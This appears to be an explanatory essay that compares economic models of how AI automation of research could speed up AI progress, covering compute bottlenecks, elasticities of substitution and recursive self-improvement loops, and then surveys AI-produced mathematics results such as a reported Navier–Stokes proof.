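In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses that the pace of AI research and development is roughly labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>. The exponents add up to 1 because he assumes that if everyone worked *X* times faster and had *X* times the compute, research would go *X* times faster.

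Ten times the labour then gives 10<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 3.5 times the progress. Doubling progress takes 2<sup>1/0.55</sup>, which is also about 3.5, times the labour. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers two quite different pairs somewhat plausible:

| Exponents for labour and compute | Pace with ten times the labour | Labour needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 5.0 times | 2.7 times |
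| 0.55 and 0.45 | 3.5 times | 3.5 times |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 2.0 times | 10.1 times |

For a tenfold increase in labour, the choice of exponents matters more than whether *p* is −0.4 or 0. Greenblatt trusts the formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold, and thinks something closer to a CES function with a ceiling could apply to larger ones.

Labour in this formula means *serial labour acceleration*, which measures AI help by how many times faster every researcher would have to do everything to get the same benefit. Having ten times as many researchers is worth much less than having the same researchers work ten times faster, because a larger group has to divide the work and coordinate. A company that runs ten AI researchers for each human one therefore does not have ten times the labour in Greenblatt's sense.

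The formula also covers only research and development. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which faster researchers do not directly enlarge. To double overall AI progress, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times as fast, which takes about 5.3 times the labour. As he understands it, a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would require about 8 times the labour. Some of the difference is due to judgement, since *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) acknowledges that many of that model's parameter values are intuitive guesses.

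Kwa estimates that compute has been growing about threefold a year. With Greenblatt's exponents, this would make research about 1.6 times faster each year even without extra labour.

### Epoch AI's argument for a compute limit

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* makes the main argument that compute will stop a software-driven acceleration. It argues against *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress keeps getting faster while people, chips and other outside inputs stay fixed. AI researchers would find algorithms that let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that such acceleration was about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input.

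But Epoch AI thinks that assumption is probably wrong, because researchers also need data from experiments. If thinking and experiments are complements, the acceleration lasts only until compute runs short. Someone then has to make and install more chips. AI could speed that up too, but only after companies deploy it throughout the semiconductor supply chain and probably in much of the wider economy.

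Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of how strongly the two inputs depend on each other in AI research, so it used one from American manufacturing, where a 2014 study by the economists Oberfield and Raval estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital. Epoch AI says that an elasticity this low would end the acceleration before software became ten times more efficient.

As further evidence, Epoch AI notes that among the kinds of software it compared, AI had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that compute matters, but companies would also buy more compute for a field that was already advancing quickly. Epoch AI also points out that software libraries and AI coding tools had already automated much of the programming in research without dramatically speeding it up. Since then,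 the pace of AI development at Anthropic has roughly doubled, although additional compute explains part of that. A doubling is well below a 5.7-fold ceiling, so it is compatible with Epoch AI's view.

Epoch AI describes all this evidence as low-quality and does not rule out an elasticity of 1 or more. It concludes that self-sustaining acceleration should count as unlikely by default.

### Davidson's replies

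Tom Davidson replied for Forethought in April 2025. He could not tell where Epoch AI's figure of less than tenfold came from, so he reconstructed the argument with the CES formula. An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a *p* of about −0.4. With equal weights, this gives the ceiling of 5.7.

This ceiling limits the pace of progress, whereas Epoch AI's figure is for the total improvement before the acceleration ends. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* explains that the two can differ because the CES function relates inputs to output within a single period and leaves out how discoveries in one period make the same chips and AI researchers more effective in the next. A low ceiling makes self-sustaining acceleration harder but does not by itself determine whether it can happen.

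**Evidence from manufacturing may not transfer.** Davidson had heard that economists' estimates of *p* ranged from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings from about 2 to about 100. The estimates have the usual statistical problems, and they often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. At an AI company, that ratio could change by many factors of ten. Manufacturers also have fewer ways to economise, since a washing machine factory, for example, has no equivalent of testing an idea on a small model.

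However, the lack of relevant data weakens every side's case. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that researchers have validated models of this type only against growth of a few per cent a year. Greenblatt's exponents and Davidson's preferred values of *p* are no better tested at high speeds than the manufacturing figure. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* concludes that targeted experiments would do more to settle the question than further use of existing data.

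**Laboratories can reorganise.** Estimates over longer periods tend to show weaker bottlenecks. Davidson's explanation, which he takes from the economist Charles Jones, is that a factory with twice the workers and the same machines gains little at first, but over the years its managers find ways of working that suit the new mix. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might complete such a change in days or weeks. They might plan it that quickly, but finding out whether a new way of working produces better models requires training some, so the reorganisation could have to wait for experiments.

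**Smarter labour differs from more labour.** Economists' estimates show what happens when a business hires more workers, but AI systems doing research could also become cleverer and think faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, who guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times faster. If they are right, raising everyone to an existing human level would exceed the ceiling of 5.7, so either that ceiling is too low or talent has an effect that the formula's *L* leaves out, though eight guesses are too few to show which.

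A commenter on the forum version of Forethought's note objected that part of this talent comes from experiments. Researchers learn which ideas are promising by seeing how earlier ones turned out, and this judgement goes out of date as the field moves on. Davidson replied that AI systems could pool their experience. If each advance takes a thousand experiments, a human expert might see ten of them, while every copy of an AI system could learn from all thousand. This would give AI better judgement for the same compute, but both accept that the judgement depends on experiments.

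**Laboratories can change what they test.** Davidson's point that more efficient algorithms allow more experiments on the same chips is strongest if researchers can learn enough from small models. A University of Chicago team, writing in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reviewed past advances and found that researchers had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate the largest ones. The transformer, for example, brings large gains at high training compute but fairly small ones at low compute, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes. A laboratory restricted to small models might have passed it over. It is hard to know from the historical record whether much better researchers would have recognised its promise from small tests.

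Davidson cites the fall in the number of large experiments as evidence that they are not the bottleneck. One commenter questioned whether the number has fallen inside individual companies. A laboratory that raises its spending per model from $1 million to $100 million can still use half its training compute for 500 experiments, each using a thousandth of the total. Davidson's impression was that the largest runs had grown faster than the laboratories' own supplies of compute, but he said he was not confident.

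**The ceilings look too low.** Davidson finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up less than thirtyfold. He argues that they could optimise every part of the system, stop bad experiments early and think of much better ideas. He therefore expects *p* to lie between −0.2 and 0. This is the weakest of his replies, because the maximum speed is what is in dispute, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low one.

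In the CES formula with a negative *p*, the scarcest input limits output. Davidson suggests that AI research may have several routes to better systems, each with its own *p*, and that researchers will choose the one that abundant labour helps most. One such route would suffice only if it can improve systems enough, and it is uncertain whether scaffolding can.

The exact value of *p* matters earlier than Davidson suggests. He says that within his preferred range it makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but with equal weights, the formula already gives a pace of about 10 for *p* = −0.2 and 32 for *p* = 0 when labour has grown 1,000-fold. His overall estimate is still cautious. He gives a 10–40% chance that, at some point, a single year of algorithmic improvements alone will have the same effect as increasing training compute at least 100,000-fold.

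### What the growth of compute implies

In a discussion of the formula in Forethought's note, one commenter pointed out that the compute available for AI experiments had grown by a factor of about 100 million in 13 years, while human labour on frontier AI had grown by a factor of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000. Compute per unit of labour had therefore risen by a factor of at least 10,000.

Suppose *p* is −0.4 and the two inputs had equal weight at the start of that period. After such a change, doubling compute would speed up progress by only about 1.5%. AI companies would have little reason to buy more, and the share of their budgets going to compute should have fallen as chips became cheaper. The commenter thought this was clearly wrong. If the inputs have equal weight today instead, doubling the number of researchers 13 years ago would have barely sped up progress, which the commenter also doubted.

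Davidson found this persuasive against the simple version of the formula, and it moved him further towards values of *p* above −0.2. Another commenter was less convinced, because the price of compute relative to wages had also changed enormously. Cheaper compute would lead laboratories to use more of it per researcher even if the two were fairly strong complements. Estimating the elasticity therefore requires comparing the change in compute per researcher with the change in relative prices. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) attempts this for AI companies and gets opposite results depending on whether the second input is total compute or large experiments.

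Davidson offered the sceptics a better model, in which *K* is the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs. If a laboratory has total compute *C*, its largest run uses *F*, and a near-frontier experiment uses 1% of *F*, the laboratory can run 100*C*/*F* such experiments. This number has not grown by many factors of ten, because *F* has grown too. Davidson guessed that effective labour had increased about tenfold over the decade, after allowing for new researchers being less skilled and getting in one another's way. With *p* = −0.4, labour would still account for about 28% of the two inputs' combined effect, down from 50%. Both inputs would therefore still matter, as they seem to in practice, and companies would have to keep buying compute just to run the same number of large experiments. The case for a low ceiling therefore depends on whether researchers need experiments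 of that size.

The first commenter also imagined a company with OpenAI's resources whose employees think ten times more slowly, and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. The commenter guessed that this company might progress ten times more slowly than OpenAI. If so, it would be odd if researchers ten times faster and much better than OpenAI's made only a small difference, since there is no apparent reason for gains to stop at the present human level. The formula with *p* = −0.4 does imply such an asymmetry. Starting from today's balance, cutting labour to a tenth slows progress by a factor of about four, while increasing it tenfold speeds progress up by a factor of only 2.4.

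Davidson called this probably the strongest argument against the model with near-frontier experiments, though not a devastating one. He thought a defender could reply that the slow company would have more compute than it could use, whereas real AI researchers say they want more. That would be evidence that real companies are closer to the point where compute starts to limit them.

He also conceded that experiments that must run in sequence could limit progress in a way this argument does not cover. Neither the CES nor the Cobb-Douglas function has a term for delay. In both, doubling *K* always raises the pace, even for a project of five two-week experiments that must run one after another.

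### Jones's model of AI in research

The models so far combine all thinking into one input, but AI may be excellent at some research tasks and useless at others. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management and no relation to the argument from Charles Jones above, takes up Amodei's question about the marginal returns to intelligence with a model of separate tasks. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, writes the pace of progress as

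*Ż* = ζ*Z*<sup>φ</sup> [∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> *r*(*j*)<sup>θ</sup> d*j*]<sup>1/θ</sup>, with θ < 0.

*Z* is whatever the research is meant to improve, such as the efficiency of an algorithm, and *Ż* is how fast it improves. The constant ζ sets the scale, and φ determines whether progress becomes easier or harder as *Z* rises. The research consists of many tasks, numbered continuously from 0 to 1. *r*(*j*) is the amount of work done on task *j*, and the integral adds the tasks together. As with *p* in the CES formula, the more negative the exponent θ is, the more the tasks with the least work done limit overall progress.

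Researchers have a fixed budget, which they divide between people and machines so as to progress as fast as possible. Suppose a share *s* of spending goes to tasks that machines already do, and machines become infinitely good at them. The pace then rises by a factor of

(1 − *s*)<sup>(1 − θ)/θ</sup>.

Jones takes *s* to be about one third, based on official statistics. With θ = −1, the limit is (2/3)<sup>−2</sup> = 2.25. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, because the rest need microscopes, buildings or materials, the limit falls to (5/6)<sup>−2</sup> = 1.44.

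AI helps much more when it also takes over tasks from people. If people keep a share *q* of the tasks they do now and AI is infinitely good at everything it does, the speed-up is limited to [*q*(1 − *s*)]<sup>(1 − θ)/θ</sup>. With the same *s* and θ, taking over a quarter of human tasks allows a fourfold speed-up, and taking over 90% allows a 225-fold one. For a tenfold speed-up, AI must take over at least about half of human tasks, however good it is at them. If it takes over 60%, it would need to become about 100 times more productive, and if it takes over 80%, only about 10 times. For Jones, the range of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than how good it is at a few of them.

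The value θ = −1 comes from an earlier study by Ahmadpoor and Jones, who estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It was negative in every field, with a median of about −1. This estimate is more relevant to research than a figure from manufacturing, but the study measured how different people's contributions combine, and AI might combine with people or experiments differently. Jones also points out that a computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

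*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) draws a similar distinction between AI becoming cheaper to run and AI becoming able to do tasks that only people could do before. It models how AI replaces human thinking and leaves the compute used in experiments for later work, though it notes that this compute could be a bottleneck. Its results are therefore more relevant to how quickly AI could take over the labour than to what happens once experiments limit progress.

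Jones expects the effect of AI to differ greatly between fields. Superintelligent AI could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all tasks are cognitive, but it might speed up progress only modestly in drug development and particle physics, where experiments make up much of the work. Machine learning, which needs both programming and experiments, falls between these groups.

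Jones's formula can give a rough estimate of this difference. If AI becomes infinitely good at everything except experiments, and θ is −1, progress can become at most four times faster when experiments take half of the research budget. When they take a twentieth, as they might in mathematics, it can become at most 400 times faster. Both limits assume that researchers can spend the money AI saves them on more experiments. If a machine learning laboratory cannot buy more chips at any reasonable price, its limit falls from four to two, the same as under Amdahl's law.

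## When faster AI research speeds itself up

The models in the previous section relate the pace of research to its inputs, but mostly leave out what happens to the results. A new theorem rarely makes the next AI prover better. If an AI system proves a conjecture about prime numbers, mathematicians can build on the proof, but the system is no faster or more capable when it looks for the next one. Machine learning research, however, may produce a better training method, which a company can use to train the AI that does its research.

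Machine learning gains less than mathematics from each hour of thought, because researchers have to test their ideas with experiments, but its gains can compound. Suppose AI immediately makes mathematics ten times faster and machine learning only twice as fast, but each new model then makes machine learning research another 20% faster. After nine such models, machine learning would also be more than ten times as fast as it was without AI. Mathematicians could use the better models too, but the acceleration would come from machine learning research.

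This acceleration may not last, because the easiest ideas run out. It continues only if each improvement speeds up research enough to offset the next one being harder to find.

### Two feedback loops

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when the gains are large enough. Its model starts with algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which doubles when researchers find a way to reach the same level of ability with half the training compute. One measure of *A*, based on the training time needed to match the pretraining loss of the 2019 language model GPT-2, rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. *Ȧ* is the rate at which *A* rises.

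The strength of each link in the model is expressed as an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. This elasticity is different from the elasticity of substitution in the previous section.

In the *self-feedback loop*, past discoveries affect the pace of new ones. They can help, because researchers build on them, or hinder, because fewer easy ideas remain. Mathematics has a loop like this too, since old theorems help prove new ones. This loop alone could accelerate research only if its elasticity were above 1, but in industries from agriculture to semiconductors the elasticity is well below that.

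The *core loop* runs through AI itself. More efficient algorithms produce a more capable AI from the same training compute, and the more capable AI finds further improvements faster. If *C* stands for AI capabilities, the strength of this loop is the elasticity of *C* with respect to *A*, multiplied by the elasticity of *Ȧ* with respect to *C*. Acceleration sustains itself when the two loops together exceed 1:

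ε<sub>*Ȧ*,*A*</sub> + ε<sub>*Ȧ*,*C*</sub> × ε<sub>*C*,*A*</sub> > 1

The threshold is 1 because acceleration here means a rising percentage growth rate, *Ȧ*/*A*. Suppose the self-feedback loop has a strength of 0.4 and the core loop 0.5, for a total of 0.9. When *A* doubles, *Ȧ* rises by a factor of 2<sup>0.9</sup>, or 1.87, which is less than double, so the growth rate falls by about 7%. If the core loop has a strength of 0.8 instead, the total is 1.2, *Ȧ* rises 2.3-fold, and the growth rate increases by about 15%. A core loop too weak to bring the total to 1 still makes research faster than it would be without AI, but the growth rate falls unless the company adds people or chips.

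### What can weaken the core loop

The elasticities can change as AI improves. AI capabilities may grow faster than the other inputs to research, and a shortage of any of those inputs weakens one of the loop's two links.

| Scarce input | Link it weakens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human labour | From capabilities to new algorithms | People still have to do the tasks AI cannot do |
| Research compute | From capabilities to new algorithms | Ideas wait for tests |
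| Inference compute | From capabilities to new algorithms | The company cannot run enough AI researchers, or let them reason for long enough |
| Data | From algorithms to capabilities | Better methods lack material to learn from |
| Training compute | From algorithms to capabilities | Some methods bring large gains only in large models |

The evidence on inference compute is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but they had almost stopped making progress by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Returns to spending on human labour diminished much more slowly. In *TasteVal* (2026), however, a model that used more inference compute got more out of the same research compute.

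A shortage of training compute could stop the loop even if AI researchers kept finding better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capabilities equal the smaller of *A* and training compute *T*, multiplied by *T*. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capabilities from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. The transformer's gains are much larger at high training compute, which suggests that real progress partly works this way. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected compute to keep growing. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for methods that work in small models.

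The loop can also stall because AI is good at improving only part of the training process. Suppose two parts each take half of the compute, and AI makes one of them vastly more efficient. Total efficiency can then at most double, as in Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues think growth is likely to speed up temporarily and then stall in this way. They expect AI to help most with improvements that take little compute to check, such as making models run faster, and less with new architectures, which take a lot of compute to test.

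### An estimate from mid-2026

To estimate the strength of the loop, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and research compute into a single quantity, research effort. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration then becomes a product of three factors:

return to research × effect of capabilities on research effort × effect of algorithms on capabilities > 1

The *return to research* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. They set it at 1 because they assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year. The estimate for efficiency comes from a 2024 study of language models. The estimate for effort is an approximation, based on staff numbers growing two- to threefold a year and the total stock of AI chips growing about 3.3-fold.

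They estimate the *effect of algorithms on capabilities* using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. A model trained with *e* (about 2.7) times as much compute scores about 6.5 points higher. They assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the score by the same amount, so their estimate is 6.5.

The remaining factor must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, two successive Anthropic models, differ by one point.

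The actual effect appears to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, while 15% per point would have produced about a ninefold gain. With the other two factors unchanged, 9% per point gives the loop a strength of about 0.6, below the 1 needed for acceleration.

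Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It is also an estimate of how much AI helps people with their own work, which is only one input to research, and the survey accompanied a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. These problems suggest that the true value was below 9%. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may have added more per point than earlier ones.

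The return to research is uncertain enough to reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency, counting every part of AI development, improves tenfold a year. With the other figures unchanged, this estimate raises the return to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, below the estimated 9%. Another listed estimate, 2.5-fold a year, raises the threshold to about 18%. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed, which would lower the return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

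In a July note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calibration also came before Anthropic and OpenAI published measurements of their own research in September 2026, and before METR's later assessment of Anthropic.

### The ratio *r*

Much of the literature asks a simpler question: would progress accelerate if AI did all the research? The answer depends on *r*, the ratio between what extra research effort adds and how quickly ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues define it in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* with the equation

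*Ȧ* = *A*<sup>1 − β</sup>*E*<sup>λ</sup>,

where *A* now stands for the quality of AI software in general and *E* for effective research labour. λ measures how much faster research goes when more labour is available. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as software improves.

Suppose AI researchers have replaced people entirely. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate *Ȧ*/*A* is then proportional to *A*<sup>λ − β</sup>, and it rises over time if λ is greater than β. The ratio is

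*r* = λ/β.

Each time the total research effort to date doubles, software quality doubles *r* times. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, continues at a constant percentage rate if *r* is exactly 1, and slows if *r* is below 1. Using averages of published estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before, and that progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half. Their calculation assumes full automation and no shortage of compute or data.

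Cunningham and colleagues use the same ratio for the return to research in their calibration, but they count all research inputs. Chan and colleagues count only labour and hold the stock of chips constant, which gives a lower *r*. If research were fully automated and experiments did not hold it back, doubling software efficiency would double research effort. The other two factors in the calibration would then multiply to 1, up from about 0.6 today. With a return of 1, the loop would be exactly at the threshold, so even full automation would not clearly produce acceleration.

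### More experiments on the same chips

If thinking and experiments are poor substitutes, as in the CES formula with a negative *p*, adding AI researchers eventually achieves little without more research compute. But better software can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers and, as Forethought points out, twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so neither input becomes scarcer relative to the other.

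In the CES formula, doubling both inputs doubles the pace of research, whatever the value of *p*. The table uses equal weights and a *p* of −0.4, the value that gave the ceiling of 5.7 in the previous section. It doesn't account for duplicated work or for ideas getting harder to find.

| Software efficiency, as a multiple of today's | Pace if only thinking becomes cheaper | Pace if experiments become equally cheap |
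|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 1,000 |

Now suppose ideas become harder to find, so that β is above zero. If only thinking comes to need less compute, research effort approaches a ceiling while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress must eventually slow, however high *r* is. If the compute needed for experiments falls at the same rate, the growth rate is again proportional to *A*<sup>λ − β</sup>, and progress accelerates whenever *r* is above 1. This holds even if the stock of chips is fixed and thinking can hardly replace experiments.

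This argument depends on the compute needed per AI researcher and per experiment falling at similar rates. AI researchers mostly use compute for inference, while many experiments consist of training models, and a method that reduces the compute needed to run a model may not reduce the compute needed to train one. If training efficiency improves more slowly, experiments will limit the pace of research. In the simplest version that treats inference and training efficiency separately, research keeps accelerating only if *r* is above 1 for both.

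The argument also fails if useful experiments have to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training run. A laboratory that puts every efficiency gain into a more capable model needs more capable test models too. An experiment at a given level of ability then takes less compute, but the required ability rises enough to cancel the saving, so the number of experiments stays the same. Chan and colleagues note that efficiency gains therefore do not remove the bottleneck by themselves.

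A laboratory could avoid this by keeping its most capable model at the same level for a while. Each efficiency gain would then let it train a model of that level with less compute and run more experiments on models of a relevant size. It could later apply what it had learned to a much larger training run. This works only if the methods carry over to the larger model, and the evidence on optimisers and training data suggests that this varies from method to method.

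### The time each cycle takes

Cheaper experiments remove a shortage, but a delay may remain between one gain and the next. The equations above treat progress as continuous, so every small gain immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, a company has to develop a method, apply it to a model and put that model to work before the loop is complete. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord examines this delay, which he calls the *generation time*. (Ord uses *r* for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point as λ/β.)

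If each cycle takes three months and doubles the quality of AI software, quality rises sixteenfold a year. That rate increases only if later cycles are shorter or bring larger gains. In continuous models with *r* above 1, software quality reaches infinity by a finite date, which nobody expects to happen literally. Ord shows that even in theory this requires the length of a cycle to shrink rapidly towards zero. If cycles have any fixed minimum length, progress can be extremely fast, but quality can't reach infinity by a finite date.

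Ord thinks such a minimum is likely. AI can change its own scaffolding in seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so Ord expects them to run out of gains if nothing else changes. In one scenario Ord finds plausible, growth speeds up while AI removes human delays, settles at a faster but constant percentage rate once the cycle can't get any shorter, and finally levels off.

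Ord also argues that an elasticity above 1 today would not prove that acceleration will continue, because the relationship could change at higher levels. But even a one-time speedup could matter a great deal. If AI made research ten times faster and research then stayed at that speed, a decade of progress at the old pace would take a year.

### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Using the ratio *r* means assuming that a thousand mediocre researchers are equivalent to some number of brilliant ones. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* drops this assumption and separates efficiency (how few resources AI needs for the tasks it can already do) from capability (the share of tasks it can do at all).

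If AI only becomes cheaper, the tasks left to people slow down the rest of the research, and if it only takes over more tasks, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more work. Each kind of progress therefore has its own condition, similar to *r* > 1, and acceleration continues only if both conditions hold.

Tadepalli estimates the return for efficiency at 1.07, barely above the threshold. AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research labour grows about 2.4-fold. The return for capability is 3.45. This estimate is based on METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon has doubled about every four months since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes just under half of its growth to better software. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI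 take over about 60% of the work that still needs people.

Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that drew the uncertain inputs from plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, which is a more robust result. Knowing efficiency's true rate of progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing everything else combined.

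Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, so its AI researchers never wait for test results. Training a better AI also takes no compute. In effect, Tadepalli treats machine learning as thinking-limited research. Including experiments might change little if they became cheaper as quickly as AI labour. Otherwise, acceleration could stop even when both of Tadepalli's conditions held.

The model may also underestimate AI. It would count a system that chose research directions better than any person as only a more efficient worker on that task, even though better choices could reduce the number of experiments needed.

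### How mathematics could help machine learning

Mathematical results could strengthen the loop if they reduced the computation needed to train or run AI. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and Ord lists a more efficient algorithm for this, found with AI in 2022, as an early example of AI contributing to its own development. The gain depends on how much of the total computation an algorithm removes. Removing 10% would make training at most 1.11 times faster.

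A larger gain might come from attention, the part of a transformer that compares each token with the others. In the standard method, doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. According to *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026), researchers had proved that, in general, no method could do substantially better, but the proof assumed the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about how quickly a computer can find two perpendicular vectors in a large collection. Faster approximate methods exist for cases where the numbers being compared meet certain conditions.

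One of the main reasons to believe the conjecture was a strong form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem takes exponential time to solve. AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and therefore its strong form, in October 2026. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) estimates that hundreds, if not thousands, of results relied on the original hypothesis, though a weaker hypothesis from 1990 remains plausible. The refutation weakens the case that much faster attention is impossible, but it does not provide a faster method, and the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis could still be true. If someone found such a method, researchers would have to test whether it was also faster on real chips and produced equally good models.

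Theory can also reduce the number of experiments researchers need, as it did by providing rules for adjusting an optimiser's settings for larger models. An AI that was good at mathematics might find more such rules, but someone would still have to train models to check them, so experiments would still partly limit how fast this kind of mathematics could advance.

Mathematics also already helps AI as training material. Chan and colleagues note that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on models attempting problems and learning from whether they succeed. A program can check many answers and proofs, so AI companies get reliable feedback without paying people to judge each attempt. This training can make the next prover better even if the problems are neither new nor important. Proving a famous theorem may improve a model no more than solving an exercise of similar difficulty.

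## What AI has done in mathematics, and how fast

In about a year, AI went from making minor improvements in mathematics to proving the field's most famous conjecture. In 2025, the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better solutions by writing and revising programs, on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved the best known answer on 23 of them and matched it on 36. Gómez-Serrano said an expert might have found any one of these results in a few months.

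In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points on a plane can be one unit apart. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes this as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. In early August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported ten more results on long-standing problems. OpenAI estimated that the text its model generated to find all ten would cost about $2,000 at public prices.

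### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) answers it by proving that a smooth flow can break down if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official statement of the problem allows such a force.

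OpenAI started on September 1, using a model it had begun training four days earlier. It assigned groups of agents, copies of the model that work on their own with tools, to every open Millennium problem and to some easier ones. One of the easier problems was about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. OpenAI then gave this solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and moved agents over from the other problems. The successful group, which had about 10,000 agents, found its proof on September 5, 88 hours after the first agents started. A different model took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step.

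Multiplying 10,000 agents by 88 hours gives 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours. This figure is only an illustration, because the agents that OpenAI moved after seeing the Euler solution can have spent at most about 38 hours on Navier–Stokes. If all 10,000 had joined at that point, the total would be 190 working years. An agent's hour is also very different from a person's. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, or at least 150,000 per agent-hour, which is roughly a long novel every hour. Much of that was presumably failed or repeated work. A group of 440 mathematicians also could not have done in one year everything that one mathematician would do in 440 years.

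The 88 hours also don't include earlier work by people. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent about a year using AI to help develop an approach by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Scientific American reports that progress was slow until August 15, when they proved that the Euler equations can break down under an outside force.

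Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI began working on Navier–Stokes after hearing of the method he and Alpöge were using. OpenAI says it acted on a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, realised only later that the rumour concerned Alpöge and Buckmaster, and did not see their work before they published it. Buckmaster had also entered drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and asked whether the model had learned from them. OpenAI first said this was unlikely but that it could not rule out some influence from anonymised data. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, reports that OpenAI later said Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system. OpenAI acknowledges that the pair's Euler result came first.

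### Hundreds of results in October

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model produced a result on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Within a day, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and revised 14 more, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

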